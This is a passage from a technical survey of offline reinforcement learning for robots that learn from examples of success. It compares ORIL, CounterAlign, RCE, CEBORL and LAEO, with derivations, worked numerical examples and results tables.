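Nine other tasks involved simulated bodies that walk, swim, balance or handle objects, with joint measurements instead of images. These datasets were much smaller, with 40 to 3,000 episodes and 1 to 53 demonstrations. ORIL did better than cloning on five tasks, about as well as cloning all the data on three, and worse on one, inserting a peg. Cloning only the demonstrations usually did worst, and it still did worse than ORIL when the researchers used every high-scoring episode as a demonstration.

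In the first of two experiments that varied the logged data, the researchers kept 189 demonstrations of an insertion task and added more unlabelled episodes. ORIL improved until it matched the expert, whereas behavioural cloning on all the data improved less consistently and sometimes got worse.

The second experiment doubled the datasets for four of the control tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. On walking, ORIL's return barely changed, from 829 to 836, while the return from cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248. On the swimming task, ORIL fell from 518 to 448 and cloning from 458 to 349. CRR can filter out actions that the Q-function rates as poor, but this did not fully protect ORIL, whose return fell 27% on humanoid running.

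The researchers also ran GAIL offline with D4PG, which has no policy constraint, and its returns were close to zero. They conclude that an offline algorithm is crucial, and earlier results with true rewards partly support this. On humanoid running, Wang and colleagues measured a return of 1 for D4PG and 586 for exponential CRR, but on walking, D4PG scored 939 and exponential CRR 901. D4PG can therefore do well on some tasks without a constraint, and GAIL's learned reward may have contributed to its failure. The GAIL experiment was not reported in enough detail to separate the two causes.

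Twenty photographs are unlikely to produce results as good as ORIL's. ORIL's positive examples were whole demonstrations, so the classifier learned to reward reaching and gripping as well as the finished task, and the policy could copy the demonstrated actions. A classifier trained on photographs of an open drawer would reward only the end of the task.

### Two classifiers for robots that follow instructions

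A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) combines learned rewards with IQL to train one. Its log contains only successful demonstrations, so the method must create negative examples.

One classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from actions that the current policy proposes for the same images. The other learns whether an action suits an instruction. Its negatives pair a recorded action with the instruction for another task, or an instruction with an action from elsewhere in the data. Kondoh and colleagues choose pairs of moderate similarity, since very different pairs are too easy and very similar ones may be correct. When they replace both the instruction and the action, the new pair may happen to match, so they treat it as unlabelled and use the non-negative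 loss of Kiryo and colleagues. The reward is a weighted average of the two log-probabilities:

$$r = (1-w)\log D_{\text{adv}} + w\log D_{\text{rel}}.$$

IQL then learns values from this reward, and the policy imitates the demonstrations with exponential weights. Kondoh and colleagues avoid negative weights because they would push the policy away from recorded actions and possibly towards actions the data don't cover.

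They tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes familiar tasks in several ways. The table gives success rates averaged over its four groups of tasks:

| Change to the task | Behaviour cloning | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Objects moved | 27% | 41% |
| Different task | 25% | 41% |
| Reworded instruction | 95% | 97% |
| Objects look different | 86% | 81% |

The largest gains came where the robot could not just repeat its training movements. When only the first classifier supplied the reward, the policy reached 38% with moved objects, which preserved most of the improvement. With a different task, it reached 31%, so the mismatched pairs contributed more there. On a physical robot, success rose by 5 to 25 percentage points on all four tasks, but each result comes from only ten trials. On CALVIN, a benchmark with more varied training data, the average number of tasks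 completed in a row rose only from 3.93 to 4.03 out of five.

The extra networks increased the number of parameters during training from 3.4 billion to 12.7 billion. Training needed at least five high-end graphics processors, compared with one for behaviour cloning. The results show that learned rewards can improve on plain imitation even in a large model, but these rewards were learned from complete demonstrations with instructions, which contain much more information than isolated photographs.

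### Rewarding the steps that lead to success

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, address the shortage of reward before the end of a task. Their robots practise online, and a simulator or a person labels each attempt as a success or failure. A classifier then compares the states and actions of successful attempts with those of failed ones, and its log density ratio supplements the outcome reward:

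$$r_h(s,a) = r_{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\;\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and $w_h^+$ and $w_h^-$ are the shares of successful and failed attempts that contain the state and action at step $h$. Clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. Gripping the handle now earns a reward if it is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones.

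Extra rewards can change which policy is best, but Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises theirs also maximises the probability of success. The theorem holds for any collection of past attempts and any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$, under these conditions:

- The same action in the same state always has the same result, although the starting state may vary.
- States and actions are countable, and the ratio comes from counts at each step, with a state and action that nobody tried receiving the lowest value.
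- Attempts have a fixed number of steps, and the return has no discount.
- After success, the robot enters a terminal state that it can reach in no other way.

The proof compares attempts that can still succeed with those that cannot. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\beta = 20$, for example, the extra reward is at least −1 per step. If a mistake makes success impossible with 40 steps left, no successful attempt can have passed through any of the remaining states at those times, so every step earns −1, for a total of −40. An attempt that still succeeds earns at least −1 per step plus 1 for success, for a total of at least −39, so it is always better.

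The argument fails if outcomes are random, because an action that once succeeded by luck may usually fail. A classifier also only approximates the counts. Even so, in experiments on physical robots, where outcomes are not strictly deterministic, success exceeded 80% on three tasks, including opening a drawer. With the outcome reward alone, the robot failed to improve on the drawer task and one of the others.

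In further tests, the log density ratio generally worked best, but other increasing functions of the score also beat the outcome reward alone. Choosing actions directly by their score, without learning long-term values, did worse. Learning also slowed as Tsao and colleagues put more successful attempts among the negatives, more evidence that false negatives do harm.

The choice of negatives also affects which policies the reward favours. Without clipping, the extra reward favours policies that resemble the successful attempts and differ from the failed ones. If the negatives were the whole log, it would favour policies that differ from the log, where an offline learner's value estimates are least reliable. A log density ratio from the engineer's original classifier therefore depends heavily on the policy constraint.

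She could try the method offline by scoring the last image of each attempt, using the scores to split the log into likely successes and likely failures, and training a second classifier to tell the two groups' states and actions apart. Tsao and colleagues did not test this, and their theorem's guarantee would cover only the outcome reward she supplied. If an attempt that opened the wrong drawer were put in the successful group, the second classifier would also reward the steps that led to opening that drawer.

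## Learning values from examples by recursive classification

The methods described so far score the logged images and then learn values from the scores, so a flaw in the scores carries over into the values. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), learns values without a reward. It trains one classifier on the photographs and the log, and the Q-function comes directly from the classifier's output. RCE was designed for robots that keep practising and needs extra safeguards when it learns from a fixed log.

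The idea came from research on reaching a single given goal. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) trained a classifier to predict whether an observation comes from the future, and used it to estimate how likely a policy is to reach a particular state. A first attempt to adapt C-learning to sets of success examples got a return of only about 0.07 on a simulated pushing task, while RCE, a new design, reached 0.2.

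### A classifier that predicts future success

Let $P^\pi(s,a)$ be the chance that the task is done at a randomly chosen future step if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Each future step is $\gamma$ times as likely to be chosen as the one before it. If the policy opens the drawer after 50 steps and the drawer stays open, this chance is $\gamma^{50}$, or 0.61 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

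In principle, a classifier $C(s,a)$ could learn this quantity by telling apart two sets of state-action pairs, those that lead to success and those drawn at random from the log. If the loss weights the first set by the overall chance of future success and the second by 1, the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = P^\pi(s,a).$$

A drawer that is open for good would have a ratio of 1 and therefore a score of 0.5.

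The engineer cannot assemble the first set, because nobody recorded which logged actions led to success and her photographs show only the finished state. RCE gets around this by splitting the chance of success into a part for the present step and a part for later steps:

$$P^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[P^\pi(s',a')\bigr].$$

The photographs supply the first part. The classifier's own prediction for the next state supplies the second, as in the temporal-difference update. The loss is

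$$-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s^* \sim p_*,\,a \sim \pi}\bigl[\log C(s^*,a)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\gamma\omega \log C(s,a) + \log(1-C(s,a))\bigr],$$

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

The first term raises the scores of the photographs. Photographs come without actions, so the current policy supplies the actions. The second term pushes down the score of every logged pair, but also pushes it up in proportion to $\gamma\omega$, so a pair that leads to a promising state keeps a high score.

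For a logged transition, the second term equals ordinary cross-entropy with a label of $\gamma\omega/(1+\gamma\omega)$ and a weight of $1+\gamma\omega$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an action brings the gripper to the handle, where $\omega = 0.5$. Then $\gamma\omega = 0.45$, so the label is $0.45/1.45 = 0.31$ and the weight is 1.45. A classifier that fits the label exactly has a ratio of $0.31/0.69 = 0.45$, which is the next state's ratio discounted by one step.

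The weight matters when the same action has different outcomes. Suppose a pull leads to a state with $\omega = 1$ half the time and to one with $\omega = 0$ the other half. The labels are 0.47 and 0, with weights of 1.9 and 1. Their weighted average is 0.31, so the ratio is again 0.45, the discounted average of the two outcomes. With equal weights, the average label would be 0.24 and the ratio 0.31.

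### Equivalence to a Bellman backup

A Bellman backup replaces the value of an action with the present reward plus the discounted value of the next step. RCE does this too. Each state-action pair effectively receives three labels: a 1 from the examples with weight $r = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s)$, a 1 from the recursion with weight $\gamma\omega$, and a 0 from the log with weight 1. The best score is their weighted average:

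$$C = \frac{r+\gamma\omega}{r+\gamma\omega+1}, \qquad \frac{C}{1-C} = r + \gamma\omega.$$

This is the backup for a Q-function equal to $C/(1-C)$ with reward $r$, although the algorithm never computes $r$. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that RCE converges when states and actions fit in a table. They also prove that, with an ideal classifier, switching to the highest-scoring action in every state never makes a policy worse.

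The ratio is only proportional to the chance of success. The full derivation multiplies the term for the examples by the overall success rate, which is unknown, and the final loss leaves it out. The implied reward is therefore $1-\gamma$ times the density ratio $p_*(s)/p_{\text{log}}(s)$. In the four-state table, where an open drawer was ten times as common among the examples as in the log, the ratio for a drawer that stays open would be 10 and the score 0.91. Leaving out the success rate scales every value by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same, but the engineer cannot read the ratio as a probability.

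Irrelevant features such as the lamp can still mislead RCE, because the density ratio still determines the reward. Memorising the photographs also harms RCE, because it makes $\omega$ close to zero throughout the log, so no information about success reaches earlier steps.

### Results with online practice

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated tasks in which the robot received measurements instead of images. RCE did better than every method that learned a separate reward. On some tasks, such as hammering a nail or moving an object from one bin to another, no competing method made any progress. The closest competitor was SQIL, which also skips reward learning. It gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else, then learns values by ordinary regression. SQIL made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

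RCE needs examples of the finished task, such as photographs of an open drawer rather than frames of the arm reaching for the handle. It failed when the researchers replaced such examples with states drawn from whole demonstrations. ORIL's classifier, by contrast, benefits from seeing every stage of a task.

The implementation also averages the label described above with a second one based on the classifier's ratio ten steps later, which substantially improved pushing and drawer opening. On a fixed log, however, the later label depends on what the logged controller did during those ten steps, so a good grip followed by a clumsy pull gets too low a label. Multi-step updates are still used offline. For example, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) includes both one-step and multi-step temporal-difference learning among its baselines.

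The experiments also revealed weaknesses that matter more offline, where the agent can't practice. The classifier's predictions were poorly calibrated, so the size of its values was unreliable even when the policy worked. On the bin task the values were too low, and the researchers got better results by using the larger of two classifiers' predictions instead of the smaller. That choice would be risky offline, where overestimates are the main danger. RCE learned three simple tasks from images but failed on image versions of the seven main tasks, as did all competing methods.

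### What goes wrong with a fixed log

To compute $\omega$, RCE needs the classifier's ratio for actions the policy would take in the next state. The log may not contain these actions, so RCE can overrate them, as ordinary offline Q-learning does. It has no policy constraint or pessimism to prevent this.

Hatch, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Example-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning without Rewards*, identify a further distortion. Suppose the positive pairs contain the learned policy's actions, while the negative pairs contain the log's. The classifier can then tell them apart partly by who chose the action, and its ratio becomes

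$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = P^\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

If the policy wrenches the handle 40% of the time and the log shows this 1% of the time, the ratio is 40 times too high, regardless of what wrenching achieves. During practice, the robot keeps adding its recent attempts to the data, so the policy stays similar to the one that produced the data, and the extra factor stays near 1. With a fixed log, the two policies can diverge, which moves the factor away from 1.

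For RCE as it actually runs, this formula overstates the damage. The recursive labels and the zeros apply to the same logged pairs, so the factor cancels in that part of the loss. It survives only in the term for the photographs, whose actions come from the current policy:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_*(s)}{p_{\text{log}}(s)}\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} + \gamma\omega.$$

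The distortion therefore starts at the success states, and the recursion spreads it to earlier steps. The original derivation avoids it by pairing the examples with actions from the average policy that produced the data. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this by cloning that policy and found no benefit, so they kept the simpler version. But their robots were practising, which kept the factor small. On the drawer log, the engineer could remove the factor by cloning the behaviour policy and using it to choose actions for the photographs, although $\omega$ would still depend on unfamiliar actions.

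### The CQL penalty and its conservative counterpart

Hatch and colleagues adapted RCE to a fixed dataset by using the penalty from CQL. They call the result CEBORL, for conservative example-based offline reinforcement learning.

CQL fits the Q-function to the usual temporal-difference target by squared error and adds a penalty on the values themselves:

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\,a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\bigr].$$

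The first part of the penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy favours, and the second raises those of logged actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

An action that the policy takes more often than the log does loses value, and one that it takes less often gains value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that the policy's average value can only fall, because the average reduction is a sum of squares:

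$$\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right) = \alpha \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} \ge 0.$$

Suppose a policy chooses each of two actions in a state half the time, while the first makes up 25% of the logged actions in that state and the second 75%. If their targets are 0.1 and 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.1$, their values become 0 and 0.53. The second value is above its target, but the policy's average value falls from 0.30 to 0.27. With limited data, $\alpha$ must be large enough to outweigh sampling error.

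CEBORL adds the same kind of penalty to the RCE loss, but applies it to the classifier's score $C$:

$$\beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\,a \sim \pi}[C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(s,a)]\Bigr).$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the subscript in $\pi_\beta$. In practice, the first average uses actions drawn from a broad distribution, such as a uniform one, instead of from the policy. The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores.

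Anyone implementing CEBORL should use the definition of $\omega$ from the RCE paper, because the CEBORL paper puts a logarithm in front of the ratio, which must be a mistake. In the worked example, the logarithm would change $\omega$ from 0.5 to $-0.69$ and the label from 0.31 to $-1.66$, which no classifier's score can match.

### Why the claimed lower bound fails

Hatch and colleagues state that, with a large enough $\beta$, the policy's average ratio never exceeds its true chance of success. They assume a table of states and actions and a penalty that uses the policy's own actions. Their proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero and rearranges the result:

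$$\frac{C}{1-C} = P^\pi - \left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_\beta} - 1\right)\bigl(\beta C - P^\pi\bigr).$$

If $\beta$ is large enough, the slack term $\beta C - P^\pi$ is positive for every action. The proof then relies on CQL's result that $\pi/\pi_\beta - 1$ has a non-negative average under the policy. This result would be enough if the slack were the same for every action, but the slack depends on the action through both $C$ and $P^\pi$. An action that is common in the log has a negative value of $\pi/\pi_\beta - 1$, and if its slack is also large, it can raise the average by more than the other actions lower it.

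The two-action state shows this happening. The policy and the log are as before, and the true chances of success are 0.1 for the rare action and 0.5 for the common one, so the policy's true average is 0.30. Solving the equation above for several penalty weights gives:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Ratio of the rare action | Ratio of the common action | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.27 |
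| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.342 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.577 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 2.79 | 1.40 |

At $\beta = 2$, the slack is 0.03 for the rare action and 0.23 for the common one. Both are positive, as the proof requires, yet the average of 0.32 exceeds the true 0.30. A larger penalty makes the error worse. At $\beta = 10$, the common action has a ratio of 2.79, although a probability of success cannot exceed 1.

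CQL avoids this because its penalty and squared error together shift each value by a constant, $\alpha$, times $\pi/\pi_\beta - 1$. In CEBORL, the shift is also multiplied by the classifier's score, becoming $\beta C(\pi/\pi_\beta - 1)$, so low-scoring actions move less and high-scoring ones more. A small change in the score can also correspond to a large change in value, since a rise in $C$ from 0.90 to 0.95 takes the ratio $C/(1-C)$ from 9 to 19. Applying the penalty to this ratio instead of the score would not restore CQL's constant multiplier, because the cross-entropy loss would still make the shift depend on the ratio.

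The proof also requires $\beta$ to be at least $P^\pi/C$ for every action, which is possible only when $\beta$ is above 1. This excludes the experiments, for which the paper lists a penalty weight of 0.1. The table shows an underestimate at that weight, but if the rare action had the 0.5 chance of success and the common action the 0.1 chance, the average would be 0.51, above the true value, which would still be 0.30. The paper's claim that the learned policy safely improves on the behaviour policy rests on the same bound, so it also lacks a proof.

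The penalty can still be useful. In the table, a higher weight always favours the common action over the rare one, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the logged actions, much as a policy constraint does. Its effect is strongest on actions that never appear in the log. At an ordinary state, no label counteracts the penalty on such an action, so even a small weight can push its score towards zero. This may explain why a weight of 0.1 helps in practice. To get CQL's actual guarantee, an engineer could use a success classifier's scores as rewards and run CQL unchanged, but the lower bound would then apply to the learned reward, including its errors.

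### Results on a log of mixed tasks

Hatch and colleagues tested CEBORL on a log that mixed five tasks from Meta-World. They placed a dial, a door, a drawer, a lever and a sliding plate on one table and recorded 1,500 attempts at each task with partly trained controllers. The learner received small camera images with no indication of which task the robot was attempting, along with 200 images of the one task it had to learn. Between 28% and 35% of the attempts at each task succeeded, so only 5% to 7% of all attempts solved any given task.

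The table gives success rates. Each combines 150 test episodes from three training runs:

| Method | Dial | Door | Drawer | Lever | Plate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBORL | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| CQL with pixel distance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| RCE | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ORIL | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
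| Behaviour cloning | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The comparison with RCE is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the average from 0.13 to 0.63. Behaviour cloning did badly because it imitated attempts at all five tasks and had no way to use the example images.

ORIL's low score is limited evidence against learning a separate reward, because the researchers trained its classifier for only 1,000 steps on isolated images, whereas ORIL was designed for whole demonstrations. Both methods used CQL in this experiment, so the difference of 53 percentage points comes from how they used the examples, but a better classifier might have narrowed it.

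The pixel-distance baseline makes CEBORL's advantage look smaller. It bases each image's reward on its average pixel distance from a batch of example images, then runs CQL. This crude reward beat CEBORL on the lever and the plate, perhaps because those objects change more of the image when they move, but it failed completely on the other three tasks. According to the paper's text, CEBORL had the best result on three of the five tasks, but the paper's table shows this only for the dial and the door.

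The most worrying result for practical use is the score of zero on the drawer task. The log contained about 420 successful drawer attempts, a share only slightly below those for the other tasks, so a lack of successes is an unlikely cause. Recursive classification can learn the task, since RCE had learned it from measurements during online practice. The researchers offer no explanation. They also did not report running CQL with the true rewards, which would have shown whether the examples or the offline learning was at fault.

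Hatch and colleagues add that the log must contain a reasonable number of failures. If almost every logged attempt succeeded, the pairs that lead to success would look much like the log as a whole, and the classifier would have little to learn from. The engineer's log easily meets this condition. For a log close to expert level, behaviour cloning would be the simpler choice anyway.

### Later work on offline versions

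CEBORL appears to have had no direct successor. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) reimplemented RCE, but only as a baseline for a different approach. Hatch and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper on contrastive control that researchers had yet to adapt update rules like RCE's to offline learning. That paper does not mention CEBORL, although Kyle Hatch was the first author of both.

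Later papers have developed parts of the approach separately. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) learns from a fixed log to maximise the probability of reaching a given goal, which is RCE's objective with a single success example. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) addresses overestimated values in online practice with a penalty based on the expected value of the success examples. That value is a natural ceiling, because no state should be worth more than one in which the task is done and stays done. Such a ceiling would catch runaway values like the 2.79 in the two-action state. The method improved learning across 19 simulated and two real tasks, but the robots could practise, so it remains untested on a fixed log.

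## Learning values by predicting which examples will be reached

Recursive classification goes wrong on a fixed log because its updates use scores for actions that the log may not contain. *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, by Hatch and colleagues, introduces a method that avoids such updates, called LAEO (learning to achieve examples offline). LAEO first learns from the recorded attempts alone which states tend to follow each action. It then uses the photographs to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a state like the ones they show.

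### A model of the future, trained on the log alone

The model, a network $f(s,a,s_f)$, scores how likely the robot is to reach state $s_f$ at some point after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training pairs each logged state and action with a later image from the same attempt and with a random image from the whole log. The later image is chosen so that each extra step of delay is $\gamma$ times as likely as the one before. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) still builds its training pairs this way.

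Let $p_\beta(s_f \mid s,a)$ be the state occupancy of the behaviour policy after that state and action. The network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{s_f \sim p_\beta(\cdot \mid s,a)}\bigl[\log \sigma(f)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{s_f \sim p_{\text{log}}}\bigl[\log(1-\sigma(f))\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns the score into a probability. This is the cross-entropy loss of a success classifier, with real futures in place of the photographs. The odds of an ideal classifier equal the density ratio, and the odds here are $\sigma(f)/(1-\sigma(f)) = e^f$. The best possible score is therefore

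$$f(s,a,s_f) = \log \frac{p_\beta(s_f \mid s,a)}{p_{\text{log}}(s_f)}.$$

To get values from $f$, LAEO assumes that the reward is $c\,p_*(s)/p_{\text{log}}(s)$. Substituting this into the definition of the Q-function gives

$$Q^\beta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s_f} p_\beta(s_f \mid s,a)\; c\,\frac{p_*(s_f)}{p_{\text{log}}(s_f)} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s^* \sim p_*}\bigl[e^{f(s,a,s^*)}\bigr].$$

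The value of an action is thus proportional to the average of $e^f$ over the photographs. The four-state log from earlier shows this at work. Suppose that pulling the handle leads to these futures:

| State | Share of log | Share of examples | Share of future after a pull | $e^f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drawer closed, arm away | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B: drawer closed, gripper on handle | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
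| C: drawer open, gripper on handle | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 7 |
| D: drawer open, arm away | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 7 |

The average over the examples is 7. The value computed from the reward is the same, because an open drawer earns $10c$ and makes up 70% of the future. If holding still led to an open drawer only 10% of the time, its average would be 1.

LAEO never trains on the photographs, so it cannot memorise them as a success classifier can. But it still has to score them correctly, and its training doesn't cover how to score a picture unlike any in the log, such as one with the engineer's hand in it. If the lamp stays on or off throughout each attempt, a picture with the lamp on never follows one with the lamp off. With the lamp off, an ideal model would then give every action a ratio of zero for a lamp-on photograph, so the engineer still needs to vary the lighting.

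LAEO also needs attempts stored in order, because it has to find later images from the same attempt. ORIL and recursive classification can use a log of shuffled transitions.

### From values to a policy

The policy maximises the logarithm of the average value plus a cloning term:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{\text{log}},\,a \sim \pi,\,s^* \sim p_*}\bigl[e^{f(s,a,s^*)}\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

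The logarithm turns the unknown constant $c$ into a fixed offset, so $c$ does not affect the balance between the two terms. The cloning term is a policy constraint. Hatch and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which they consider weak.

In nearly all their experiments, however, the policy maximised the average of $f$ instead of the logarithm of the average of $e^f$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $f$ is never larger, so raising it raises a lower bound on the original objective. But the two objectives can favour different actions. Suppose there are two success examples and two possible actions:

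| Action | Ratio for example 1 | Ratio for example 2 | Average ratio | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to one outcome | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Keep both within reach | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |

The first action has the higher value, but the average of $f$ favours the second.

The true average suits tasks where the examples show alternative outcomes and any one of them is enough, such as putting a parcel in any of several bins. The average of $f$ suits tasks where the examples show one outcome with small variations, all about equally easy to reach. It is also less sensitive to a single ratio that the network greatly overestimates, but it is very sensitive to errors in tiny ratios. If the network gives an unreachable example a ratio of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the average of $f$ changes as much as if the network had given a reachable example a ratio of 10 instead of 1.

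The form of the network makes the difference clearer. It computes $f$ as an inner product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f)$, where $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn their inputs into lists of numbers. The average of $f$ over the examples is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\bigl[\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s^*)\bigr] = \phi(s,a)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\bigl[\psi(s^*)\bigr].$$

The policy aims at a single averaged goal, no matter how many photographs the engineer supplies. This can work well if $\psi$ maps all the photographs to similar representations. If they show a drawer in five different places, the average may not correspond to any real state.

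### One step of improvement

The value $Q^\beta$ describes what happens if the robot takes an action and then behaves like the controllers that produced the log. Choosing the action with the highest value is one step of policy improvement. Most offline algorithms take many such steps, estimating the values of each improved policy before improving it again.

Stopping after one step can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the log contains two ways of taking hold of the handle:

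| First move | Logged controllers then pull | Pull opens the drawer | Value under the log | Value if the robot always pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip | 20% | 100% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Fingertip hook | 60% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

LAEO picks the hook because the logged controllers did better after choosing it. In the next state it improves on them by always pulling, so it succeeds half the time, more often than any logged controller. A second step of improvement would show that a firm grip always works.

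In return, LAEO needs no temporal-difference learning. The behaviour policy produced the log, so the recorded futures are samples of what that policy does. Training can match an action directly with an image fifty steps later, without passing estimates back one step at a time. Evaluating a different policy is harder because the log doesn't contain that policy's futures, so an algorithm would have to piece them together from estimates.

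Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested how much later steps are worth when the log includes rewards. They used the same policy constraint throughout and varied only the number of steps. The table shows scores on D4RL's locomotion datasets:

| Log | One step | Several full steps | Continual small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained controller | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
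| Walker, half-trained controller | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained controller | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, random actions | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

One step of policy improvement clearly outperformed several when the behaviour policy was already reasonable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why further steps can hurt. The more the policy differs from the logged behaviour, the less data there is to evaluate it. Each step also favours actions with overestimated values, and the next step builds on those errors. Further steps helped on two of the random logs, where imitating the behaviour policy is of little use. They can also help when a large log covers most states and actions.

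These experiments still estimated the behaviour policy's values with temporal-difference updates, so a method can take a single step without learning from recorded futures.

A single step of improvement can also be split into several smaller policy updates. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) train a chain of policies, each of which must stay close to the previous one instead of to the log. With TD3+BC, four policies in a row raised the average score from 41.9 to 79.9 under a moderately weak constraint, but only from 66.6 to 69.1 under a strong one. Their experiments with IQL are a better guide to LAEO, because neither method's values depend on the policy being trained. Those results were mixed, with gains on some datasets and collapses on others. The chain also cannot correct the choice of the fingertip hook, since every policy in it uses the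 same values.

### When the log contains hidden information

Recorded futures can be misleading if whoever controlled the robot knew something the learner doesn't. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a windy corridor beside lava. The expert can feel the wind and walks forward only when it is safe, so walking forward almost always leads to the goal in the recordings, and a contrastive model gives it a high value. A robot that cannot sense the wind then walks forward at the wrong moment.

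Their method, CauCRL, assumes a bad outcome wherever the data leave one possible. When the states and actions fit in a table, the worst case is easy to calculate. If the expert walked forward 60% of the time and always succeeded, the learner can count on walking forward to succeed in only 60% of cases, because the data don't include what would have happened in the other 40%. CauCRL learns such a pessimistic model from successful and failed attempts, uses it to simulate futures, and trains the contrastive model on them. In tests with single goals, Huang and colleagues report substantially higher success rates than with ordinary contrastive learning.

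In the drawer log, the hidden information is who was controlling the arm. Suppose operators open the drawer 90% of the time from a certain state, whichever move they make first, and scripts open it 5% of the time. If operators made 80% of the logged nudges in that state but only 20% of the grips, a nudge gets a value of 0.73 and a grip 0.22, although the two moves are equally good. The engineer could reduce this bias by recording which controller made each attempt and giving that information to $f$. Temporal-difference learning would also help, because it bases later values on the policy's own next action, regardless of who made the move. It would not help in the corridor, where even the recorded next step depends on wind that the learner cannot observe.

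### LAEO's experiments

Hatch and colleagues tested LAEO on six simulated tasks. In four of them, an arm had to reach a point or push a block, with either measurements or images as input. In the other two, it had to open a window or close a drawer using measurements. The logs came from several stages in the training of another agent, and 45% to 50% of the attempts in them succeeded.

The comparison methods were behaviour cloning and two versions of ORIL's approach, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the positive-unlabelled loss. LAEO clearly did best on both pushing tasks and the window task. On the two reaching tasks, all three methods that used the examples did about equally well and beat cloning. Closing the drawer was so easy that even cloning succeeded almost every time. On three further logs, in which only 8% to 12% of attempts succeeded, LAEO again did at least as well as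 the other methods.

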